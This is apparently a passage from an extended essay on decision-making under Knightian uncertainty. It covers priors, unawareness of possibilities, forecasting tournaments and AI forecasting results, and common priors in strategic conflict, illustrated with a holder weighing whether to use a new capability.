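The usual argument for starting from one-half is the equal-probability rule that Gilboa and colleagues tested with made-up words, which Keynes named the principle of indifference. The probabilities it gives depend on how an agent lists the possibilities, and a different list can change what the agent should do.

Suppose the holder knows nothing about how a confrontation would go, so it treats every outcome it lists as equally likely. Its chance of winning is 1/2 if it lists "win" and "lose", but 1/3 if it adds "stalemate". Suppose also that a stalemate, like a defeat, leaves the holder with none of the resource and 10 units of costs. Fighting is then worth 40 units on the first list and about 23 on the second. If the rival makes its original offer of 35, the holder should fight on the first list and settle on the second.

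Using a continuous scale doesn't solve the problem. Keynes takes a substance whose specific volume, the space a unit of mass takes up, is somewhere between 1 and 3. Indifference over specific volumes makes the specific volume equally likely to be above or below 2. But density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and indifference over densities makes the density equally likely to be above or below 2/3. A density of 2/3 is a specific volume of 1.5, so the same ignorance puts the median specific volume at both 2 and 1.5.

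The flat prior over success rates has this weakness too. Suppose the capability works only if its guidance and its power supply both work, and the two are independent. Someone with a flat prior over the whole system's success rate gives it a 1/2 chance of working, but a flat prior over each part's success rate gives the system a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance. Engineers could reasonably describe the capability either way.

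Keynes borrows another example from the German philosopher Johannes von Kries. Two cards from different packs lie face down. Someone turns one over, and it is black. If each card was equally likely to be black or red, the other has a 1/2 chance of being black. But if "both black", "both red" and "one of each" were equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

The holder faces the same choice about its capability's first two trials. The flat prior agrees with the three-way list, since one success raises the chance of another to 2/3. Treating each trial as a separate even chance makes every sequence of results equally probable, so no number of successes would move the holder from 1/2. Keynes concluded that only this second assumption is legitimate, because a mixed pair can come about in two ways and each matching pair in only one. By his standard, the principle of indifference supports a prior under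 which past results never change the prediction, rather than the flat prior, and that is useless to a holder planning a series of tests.

Gilboa and colleagues find the principle convincing only in special cases. One is a physical symmetry, such as that of a coin. Another is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black pockets, where any reasonably smooth prior over where the ball stops makes the two colors about equally probable. War has neither feature, and they argue that a Martian who knew nothing about wars on Earth would have no rational basis for giving one a 50% chance. People on Earth know too much to treat war and peace as symmetrical, but too little to calculate a probability from past cases.

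Most Bayesians would agree that the holder should use what it knows instead of assigning equal probability to every item on a bare list. Its knowledge of the guidance system and the power supply gives it a reason to prefer one description to another. This makes the prior less arbitrary, but the prior no longer represents ignorance, and people who weigh the same knowledge differently will still get different numbers.

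### When data cannot correct the prior

Bayesians reply that evidence eventually outweighs the prior, and this is true for the two Beta priors. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, Beta(1, 1) gives a probability of about 0.70 that the next trial succeeds, and Beta(100, 100) gives about 0.67. But in some situations the conclusion still depends on the prior even with unlimited data.

Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* uses the ultimatum game as an example. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a pot. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot that way. Otherwise, both get nothing. People often refuse small offers. They may dislike unfair treatment, or want a reputation for refusing so that they get better offers later.

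In Clifton's model, the responder considers any offer below 0.4 of the pot unfair. Accepting an unfair offer costs the responder F in resentment, and refusing it brings an expected future benefit of I. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if it is larger than F + I. Clifton compares two hypotheses:

| | F | I | Smallest acceptable offer in the observed games | Smallest acceptable offer when there is no future play |
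|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness motive | 0.15 | 0.05 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.15 |
| Reputation motive | 0.05 | 0.15 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.05 |

The two hypotheses predict the same answer to every offer in the observed games, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. A proposer that starts at 50% for each will still be at 50% after watching ten million of these games.

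Now the proposer makes an offer in a game that both players know will not be repeated, so reputation has no value. The responder will accept an offer just over 0.15 under either hypothesis, which leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just over 0.05 would leave the proposer with about 0.95, but the responder will accept it only if its motive is reputation. If the proposer considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the low offer has an expected payoff of about 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so it makes the higher offer. If its prior gives the reputation motive 90%, the low offer's expected payoff is about 0.855, slightly more than 0.85, so it makes the low offer. If the responder in fact cares about fairness, both players then get nothing.

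Clifton admits to choosing a prior that produces this result, and the prior barely does so, since at 89% the proposer would make the safe offer. The proposer gives up a sure 0.85 for a gamble that it estimates is worth 0.005 more. This narrow margin does not affect the main point, which is that a proposer can have enough data to predict the responder's behavior perfectly in the observed games and still have only its prior to go on when the conditions change. The total a + b, or any other count of observations, would greatly overstate what the proposer knows about the new game.

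Different evidence could separate the hypotheses. If the proposer saw how the responder answered an offer of 0.10 in an anonymous game with no future play, it would learn the motive at once. Experimenters can arrange such a game, but opponents in a real confrontation may have reasons to prevent it. Clifton points out that agents sometimes act to hide their private information, and that each agent may also have to model what the others believe about it, so more hypotheses fit the same behavior. A responder who would accept 0.05 in a final game does better if the proposer thinks it would refuse, so it has good reason to act as if it cares about fairness until then.

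## Possibilities nobody has listed

Clifton's proposer could not tell which of two hypotheses was true, but one of them was. An agent is worse off if the true hypothesis is missing from its list. Decision theorists call this problem unawareness, which the economist Burkhard Schipper describes as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information" (quoted in Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*).

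Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give an example based on events in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her table has a column in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't, but none in which it eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other pest controls that Australians introduced turned out badly. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if the agent could include it in the decision without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they lacked the concept, but a person can also be unaware of something familiar that has slipped their mind.

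Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a low probability. Someone who thinks an accident has a one-in-a-million chance can insure against it and watch for signs of it. People can also be aware of some events that are called "unforeseeable." *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty* uses that word for economic changes whose timing and effects nobody can know objectively, even if people foresaw that such changes might happen. People who foresaw such a change could have included it in their tables.

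Possibilities nobody has listed are the best argument that Knightian uncertainty differs in kind from ordinary risk. A prior over success rates, however wide, gives no probability to an effect unrelated to the success rate. Savage's theorem starts from a given list of states and acts, and his way of handling doubts, splitting a state in two, works only for doubts the agent can put into words. No bookmaker can offer the agent a bet on an effect that neither of them can describe. The agent can therefore satisfy every axiom and still leave out the possibility that matters most.

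### When the truth is not on the list

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who secretly tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she initially thought the kitchen was equally likely to be careful or careless, Bayes' rule now gives a probability of about one in three million that it is careful.

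Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose she had thought of this at the start, given it a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. The five results would have raised the probability of contamination to about 86%. Without that hypothesis, more testing makes her more confident in the wrong answer, because each positive result multiplies the odds in favor of a careless kitchen by 20.

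Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it leaves out the truth. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning require the truth, or a close enough model of it, to be among the hypotheses. Otherwise, even unlimited data may not help. Suppose a device succeeds half the time, but an agent considers only success rates of 30% and 60%. Each success doubles the odds in favor of 60%, and each failure multiplies them by 4/7. One success and one failure together multiply them by 8/7, so 100 trials with 50 successes multiply them by about 800. The agent becomes almost certain that the rate is 60%. If someone keeps offering it tickets for 0.55 that pay 1 when the device succeeds, it will keep buying them and lose an average of 0.05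 on each.

Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the problem, because the rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. The agent can check separately whether its favorite hypothesis fits the data. A 60% success rate should typically give roughly 585 to 615 successes in 1,000 trials, so a total near 500 would show that something is wrong. The inspector could also notice that even a careless kitchen rarely produces five infected dishes in a row. But such a check does not show which possibilities the agent has left out, and a holder that has never used its capability against an opponent has little data to check.

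### A hypothesis called "something else"

One Bayesian reply is to complete the list with a catch-all, a hypothesis that covers everything the agent has not thought of. Savage proposed this in a 1962 discussion, part of which appears in Barnard (2015), *The "catch-all" factor*. The statistician George Barnard had objected that the probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to 1, and that nobody can list them all. Savage answered that a person can always add "something else", which will usually have a very small probability. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities would be "particularly vague".

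Savage thought this vagueness did little harm. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive element. It might not have one, because it could turn directly into gas or behave like glass. But a scientist can still assume that it has a melting point and use Bayes' rule to estimate it. In the same way, once its capability has passed the test, the holder can say that plain success is twice as likely as plain failure, whatever "something else" would have predicted.

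The holder needs more than that ratio to decide. Suppose the holder starts with 5% on "something else", 38% on plain success and 57% on plain failure. After the pass, the probability of "something else" could be anything from 0 to about 9%, depending on how likely a pass was under a hypothesis with no content. The holder also doesn't know what payoff to enter for "something else". Barnard objected that probability, unlike a comparison of two hypotheses, should give the odds on one hypothesis against "the rest of the universe".

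Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the complaint and leave the catch-all's probability unknown. Their inspector can say how much more likely a careless kitchen is than a careful one, but not how likely either is. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated, she gives it some of the catch-all's probability. An agent who follows this scheme no longer has a precise prior. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the agent also loses the usual guarantee that its beliefs will converge on the truth, although a revised scheme keeps a version of that guarantee.

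De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks critics have exaggerated the difficulty of assessing possibilities nobody has listed. For example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. They may have good reason to think the book is probably neither, even though they can't say what else it might be. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can likewise be confident that the right theory is one nobody has formulated yet. De Canson adds that many ordinary hypotheses are just as hard to assess.

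These examples show that an agent can sometimes have evidence about the probability of a catch-all, but they are less helpful for judging its consequences. The person with the wrapped book can expect to be surprised without knowing whether they will enjoy reading it, and the holder could know that new weapons often have unexpected effects without knowing how bad those effects will be.

### Estimating the chance of a surprise

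A forecaster can use past surprises to estimate the probability of the catch-all. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. One formula for this chance is θ/(θ + n), where n is the number of animals caught so far and θ, a positive number, measures how readily new species turn up. If θ = 1, the chance is 1/10 after nine animals and 1/100 after ninety-nine.

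The biologist can use the formula without describing the new species. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that Sandy Zabell's work on this problem uses hypotheses abstract enough to cover whatever turns up. The holder could apply the formula to the first uses of other new weapons. With nine such cases, sorted by their main side effect, and θ = 1, the formula would give a 10% chance that the holder's own capability will have a new kind of side effect.

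The answer depends on θ. If θ = 5, the chance after nine cases is 5/14, or about 36%. The nine cases give some guidance about θ, since they should contain about three different kinds of side effect on average if θ = 1 and between five and six if θ = 5. But the holder still has to decide which weapons are similar enough to count, which was Knight's problem with the factory extension. If no earlier case counts, n is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1 for any θ, because the first observation is always of a new kind. The formula also assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which is unlikely if opponents learn from earlier cases. And it gives only the probability of a surprise, so the column for "something else" still has no payoff.

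### Revising beliefs after a discovery

An agent also needs a way to change its beliefs when somebody thinks of a missing possibility. Bayes' rule cannot do this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the holder of a capability gives it a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure, then realizes that using it might draw in a third party and lead to an outcome that is neither. If the holder gives this outcome 10%, success falls to 36% and failure to 54%, still in the ratio 2 to 3. The method is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule would undo the change, returning the probabilities to 40% and 60%, if the holder later ruled out the third party.

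The rule specifies how to adjust the existing probabilities after a discovery, but it does not determine the 10% given to the new possibility. Chakravarty and colleagues quote Karni and Vierø's statement that their theory does not predict the probability of new events.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a person whose partner claims to be working late sees the partner enter a close friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone else then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, and the change seems rational. A defender of the rule could say that the person first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that no new evidence arrives to explain the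 second step. The holder would be in the same position if it realized that the rival might have a spy among its engineers, since this would make failure more likely relative to success.

In a confrontation, the other side may decide which possibilities to reveal. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes this as a potential objection to using reverse Bayesianism in strategic settings. If the rival mentions the third party on the eve of the holder's decision, the holder should ask why, and the answer may change the other probabilities too. The paper addresses this by applying the rule only to the kinds of opponent that the newly informed player cannot rule out.

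### A prior over every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a more ambitious solution in the 1960s. An agent could start with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, instead of adding hypotheses as it thinks of them. In this universal prior, a program L bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program gets about 1/1,000 and longer programs get less. Every program gets some weight, so if the agent's observations follow any computable pattern, the true hypothesis is on the list from the start.

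This limits how many bad predictions the agent can make. Suppose a program of L bits generates exactly what the agent sees. Whenever the agent observes something to which it gave a probability of one-half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the true program's share of the total probability. That share starts at 2^(−L), so it can double at most L times before it reaches 1. The agent can therefore make at most about L predictions this bad, however long it observes.

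No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because it would have to determine which programs never finish running. Any practical version leaves out programs that are too long or too slow, so the true explanation may again be missing. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, because that choice changes the length of each program. This makes little difference after a long series of observations, but a holder deciding on a first use has no such series, so its choice of language could determine whether it fights. An agent can also predict what it will observe without knowing how much it will care about the result.

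### Opponents as complex as the agent

Aryal and colleagues argue that an agent cannot expect its list of hypotheses to include the truth, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. A full model of a rival agent would have to include the rival's model of the first agent, which would include the first agent's model of the rival. If the two have similar amounts of memory and computing power, neither can fully model the other. Aryal and colleagues favor infra-Bayesianism, which judges actions by their worst case over sets of hypotheses.

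More memory would not fully solve the problem, as a simple game shows. Every day the rival guards one of two gates, and the holder uses Bayes' rule to predict which. The rival has a copy of the holder's prediction method, runs it each morning, and guards the gate that the holder considers less likely, or the left one if the two are tied. The holder therefore never assigns more than a 50% probability to the gate the rival actually guards.

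Suppose the holder's list included a correct description of this rival, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the doubling argument, that probability would at least double every day and would exceed 1 after ten days, which is impossible. So the list cannot have included the correct description, and the same reasoning applies to any other list and any starting probability above zero. The universal prior does not help, because a rival that could run it would be uncomputable and so would not be among its hypotheses.

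The game shows why opponents are harder to predict than the weather. A rival that can anticipate the holder's predictions has a reason to act in ways the holder hasn't considered. Real rivals don't have a copy of the holder's mind, however, and the holder can limit the damage by treating the rival's choice as a coin toss.

### Adding a column to the holder's table

In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the decision table and discuss how an agent can fill it in, rather than concluding that rational choice is impossible here. Their example is someone deciding whether to have a child, who expects parenthood to involve experiences that they can't yet imagine.

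The holder can first work out how bad the unlisted outcomes would have to be to change its decision. After the successful test, using the capability is worth about 57 units if nothing unlisted happens, and the settlement is worth 35, assuming it has no unlisted outcomes of its own.

| Chance of an unlisted outcome | The holder should settle if unlisted outcomes average less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | −2,110 |
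| 5% | −377 |
| 10% | −160 |
| 20% | −52 |
| 30% | −16 |

If the unlisted outcomes have a 10% probability, for example, the listed ones contribute 0.9 × 56.7 = 51 units to the value of fighting. The unlisted ones would have to subtract more than 16 units to make fighting the worse choice, so their average value would have to be below −160. In an ordinary defeat, the holder loses only 10 units. If the worst the capability could do were to ruin the resource, the holder could fight without knowing what the unlisted outcomes are. If it could start a wider war, their average may be below −160.

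Economists have proposed assigning a value to the unknown itself. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), an agent's choices reveal the utility it assigns to consequences it cannot describe, which reflects whether the unknown frightens or excites it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a similar value in a model where agents learn about causes and effects. In that model, the unknown appeals to an agent only when the outcomes it knows about are poor. Steele and Stefánsson consider a general attitude to the unknown a last resort. Such an attitude may describe how someone feels about surprises, but it gives no reason to expect good or bad surprises from this particular capability.

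They suggest that the agent ask how it would value the outcome if it knew more but were otherwise the same. Suppose the holder thinks there is a 1/4 chance that it would then value the surprise at −300 and a 3/4 chance that it would value it at −20. It should now value the surprise at the average, −90. It should then fight if the chance of a surprise is 10%, but settle if the chance is 20%. According to Stefánsson, there are no general rules for discoveries that an agent did not expect, but an agent that expects its awareness to grow faces strict limits on how it can expect to respond.

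These limits concern consistency, so they do not determine whether the holder should give −300 a weight of 1/4 or 1/2. With a weight of 1/2, the average would be −160, and at a 10% chance of a surprise the holder would be indifferent between fighting and settling. Steele and Stefánsson would have the holder look at similar past decisions. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin had already proposed this kind of inference for environmental interventions, where they suggest that surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson can differ between types of decision, so that surprises after a career change, for example, might sometimes be moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. First uses of weapons may have a worse record than career changes, but the holder would again have to decide which earlier weapons resemble its own.

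## Forecasting records for events without close precedent

If nobody has grounds for assigning a probability to a one-off event, the probabilities people give should be no better than guesses, or at least no more informative than a word such as "unlikely". Researchers can check this by collecting many such probabilities and comparing them with the outcomes, much as Knight's employer learns how often a manager is right. The events need not resemble one another, because the researchers are measuring the forecaster's accuracy. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a related reply to Keynes, that every event is unique in some way and that its precedents depend on what one compares it with.

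### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An adviser who says a capability has a 40% chance of working scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it works and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it fails. Neither score shows whether 40% was reasonable, so researchers average the scores over many forecasts.

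Suppose three forecasters consider the same ten events, five of which happen. The first says 50% every time. The second says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. The third says 100% for the events the second put at 80%, and 0% for the rest.

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.20 |

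A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The first two forecasters are calibrated, but only the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The third can also tell them apart but is overconfident. The Brier score rewards both skills, as well as honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance expects a score of 0.24 from saying so, and a worse score of 0.33 from saying 10%.

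### Vague words and rounded numbers

Officials often avoid giving numbers. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, describes a report that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The report gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Its author meant this as a warning and later said that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it.

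Numerical probabilities can confuse people too. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan. Their answers ran from 30% to 95%, and Obama reportedly said that the debate had provided "not more certainty but more confusion". Bin Laden was there, so the adviser who said 95% has by far the best Brier score. But one outcome cannot show that the evidence supported 95% rather than 70%.

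Friedman uses "agnostics" for people who think such estimates are too unreliable to be useful. Taken to its extreme, their view would make it impossible to say that one policy is more likely to succeed than another. In a milder version, people can sort events into broad categories, but any finer distinction is arbitrary.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the milder version with data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and scored it again. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If the extra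 detail had been arbitrary, rounding should not have made the scores consistently worse.

The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions. Seven categories resemble the scale of phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend, three resemble "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two resemble saying only "we judge that". The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers from each year.

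| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Every figure except the 0.2% is statistically distinguishable from zero. The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Someone who correctly gives an event a 3% chance scores 0.0009 when it does not happen, but 0.0625 if the forecast is rounded to 25%.

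So the forecasters' numbers carried information that vague words would have lost, though their precision had a limit. Rounding made forecasts detectably less accurate on the average question only when it left fewer than about six categories. For the average superforecaster, the threshold was about eleven. The holder from the earlier example should fight only if its chance of success is above 45%, so it needs to tell 40% from 50%. Six equal categories would put both figures in the band from 33% to 50%, but eleven would separate them.

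A defender of imprecise beliefs can accept all this. Forecasters had to give a single number, so the tournament could not show whether they would rather have given a range. A good average over 380 questions also doesn't show that the evidence justified a precise figure on each of them.

When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding even slightly improved the whole group's score on the median question, which suggests that ordinary forecasters were overconfident at the extremes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and finds the officials "overwhelmingly overconfident", although two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

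### Longer horizons and conditional questions

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested longer horizons by scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. Only 5 of the 42 forecast targets did so within 25 years. Specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Someone who knew the overall frequency of yes answers in advance and gave it as every forecast would have scored about 0.078. On changes to national borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and accuracy fell faster as the horizon lengthened.

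These results count against the view that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers also chose slow-changing matters with known antecedents, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Pakistan had never tested a nuclear weapon in 1988, but several other countries had, and it was fairly easy to see that Pakistan was likelier than most to do so.

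In 1997 the researchers also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, a much rarer event. No such use had occurred by 2022, so a forecaster who gave it a 0% chance over 25 years scores 0, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. Had there been a nuclear war, they would have received much worse scores of 1 and 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear war had taken place before 2022. A forecaster's record can therefore look excellent because a disaster did not happen, however probable it was.

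The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by mid-2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on short-horizon questions. One ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern novel, one-off events. The comparison relies on extrapolating from human forecasts made in 2024. Even so, it is hard to see how a computer could match skilled people on such questions if the available evidence did not help predict the outcomes.

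But the holder needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if it uses the capability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody can check them unless the condition comes true. If the holder settles, nobody will learn whether 40% was a good estimate. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with a strategy game, which they can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

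### Forecasts of AI progress

The development of AI has been much harder to forecast. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts would get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not skeptical of new technology in general.

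*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

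Todd attributes some of the error to often forecasting a value halfway between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. A Bayesian equally confident in both trends would give this average as the expected value, but it described neither trend. A forecaster who also stated the spread would have been less surprised.

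The misses are also correlated. Anyone who assumed the slower trend would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, coding and revenue. A long list of failed AI forecasts may therefore reflect one or two mistaken assumptions, and it is weaker evidence against forecasting in general than the same number of independent failures would be.

Some people forecast the same events well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly as accurate on a benchmark of machine learning research, but their forecast for AI companies' earnings was about half the actual figure. Others overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that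 progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

A Bayesian can say that AI progress was forecastable and that many people had a poor prior, but anyone who wanted advice in early 2025 would still have had to decide whose prior to use. Superforecasters had the best general record but were among the least accurate on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about long-run risks, so it gave little help in choosing among those views.

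The records also leave out any event that nobody thought to ask about. A tournament can include a question about a particular country's first nuclear test, but not one about a side effect of a new weapon that its designers have never imagined. A question also needs an outcome that judges can check, and Open Philanthropy notes that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to assess. Good scores support giving probabilities to new events that resemble old ones in some useful way, but they give less support as the resemblance weakens.

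### Talking across the disagreement

People who disagree about how far to trust such probabilities can misunderstand each other. To help prevent this, Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two sets of norms in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for possible gaps in that model. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still give it a 10% or 20% chance, because imagination is a poor guide to the subject. Ngo's Knightian uncertainty differs from the kind Keynes described, since the speaker puts a rough number on it. One reader suggested calling it "model error" instead.

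Ngo's main example is a conversation about AI. One person says the chance of an existential catastrophe is 90%. The other replies that nobody can predict the future well enough to be so confident, and they end up arguing about forecasting instead of AI. Ngo recommends describing the model ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive") rather than asserting the outcome. A speaker who does give a number should say whether it includes an allowance for gaps in the model. The listener can then examine the reasons and decide how much to allow for those gaps.

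The size of the allowance can matter a great deal. Suppose an adviser's model gives an event a 90% chance, and the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. That gives 63% for the event, 7% against it and 30% unassigned. Ngo admits that people often add the unassigned part to whichever side they think does not bear the burden of proof, which would put the event's probability here at either 63% or 93%. Another reader objected that doubt about a model is reassuring only if there is reason to expect a better outcome when the model fails. If the adviser would still give the event a 90% chance in that case, the total stays at 90%.

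Ngo thinks the allowance often makes little difference to what people should do, since they usually have to act on the best model they have. This is less true when the stakes are lopsided, as when the holder's capability might start a wider war. Ngo would base the allowance on things like how long a person has studied a subject and how many successful predictions they have made. An adviser who has forecast many AI benchmarks has such a record, but an adviser on the first use of a new weapon may have no relevant record and would then have to guess the allowance as well as the probability.

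## Rivals who share information but not a prior

A rival's choice depends partly on what it expects the holder to do, as in the game with the two gates. Suppose the rival is deciding how much to offer the holder not to use its capability. Using it is worth 100p − 10 units to the holder, where p is the holder's own probability of success. An offer of 30 is enough if p is 40%, but the rival has to offer 50 if p is 60%. To choose an offer, the rival needs to estimate the holder's belief as well as the quality of the capability. The holder wants the rival to overestimate p, so it has to think about what the rival believes about p and how the rival would interpret a show of confidence. The rival then has to think about what the holder expects it to conclude, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

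### Player types and the common prior

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi found a way to handle this regress. He gave each player a type, which covers everything the player privately knows. The types are drawn at random from one probability distribution, the common prior, which all the players accept. Each player then learns their own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of the others' types.

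Suppose the holder runs a secret test of its capability, which has an even chance of passing. The rival has a spy whose report on the result is right 80% of the time, and both sides know all of this. The holder's type is the test result, and the rival's type is the report.

| | Spy reports a pass | Spy reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability passed | 40% | 10% |
| Capability failed | 10% | 40% |

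A rival whose spy reports a pass puts the probability of a pass at 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%. A holder whose capability passed thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival received that report and puts a pass at 80%, and a 20% chance that the rival puts it at 20%. Either side can calculate the next layer of beliefs, and the one after that, from the same four numbers.

For this to work, the players need a shared list of possible types, but they don't need to assign those types the same probabilities. If the holder thought the spy was right 80% of the time and the rival thought 60%, and each knew the other's figure, they could still calculate every layer using two tables. The common prior is therefore an additional assumption. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, defend it by asking what two sides would believe before they knew anything. They argue that if every difference in belief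 comes from private information, which they take to include a person's background as well as secret intelligence, both sides should start from the same probabilities. Critics dispute that every difference comes from information.

### Why a common prior rules out known disagreement

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

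Suppose it is common knowledge that the holder gives its capability a 60% chance of success and the rival gives it 30%. Consider all the situations that fit what is common knowledge. The holder's private information divides these situations into groups, and the holder would say 60% in every group, so the probability of success across all the situations must be 60%. The rival's information divides the same situations into different groups, and the rival would say 30% in every one, so the probability across all of them must also be 30%. These two totals can differ only if the holder and the rival have different priors, which give the situations different weights.

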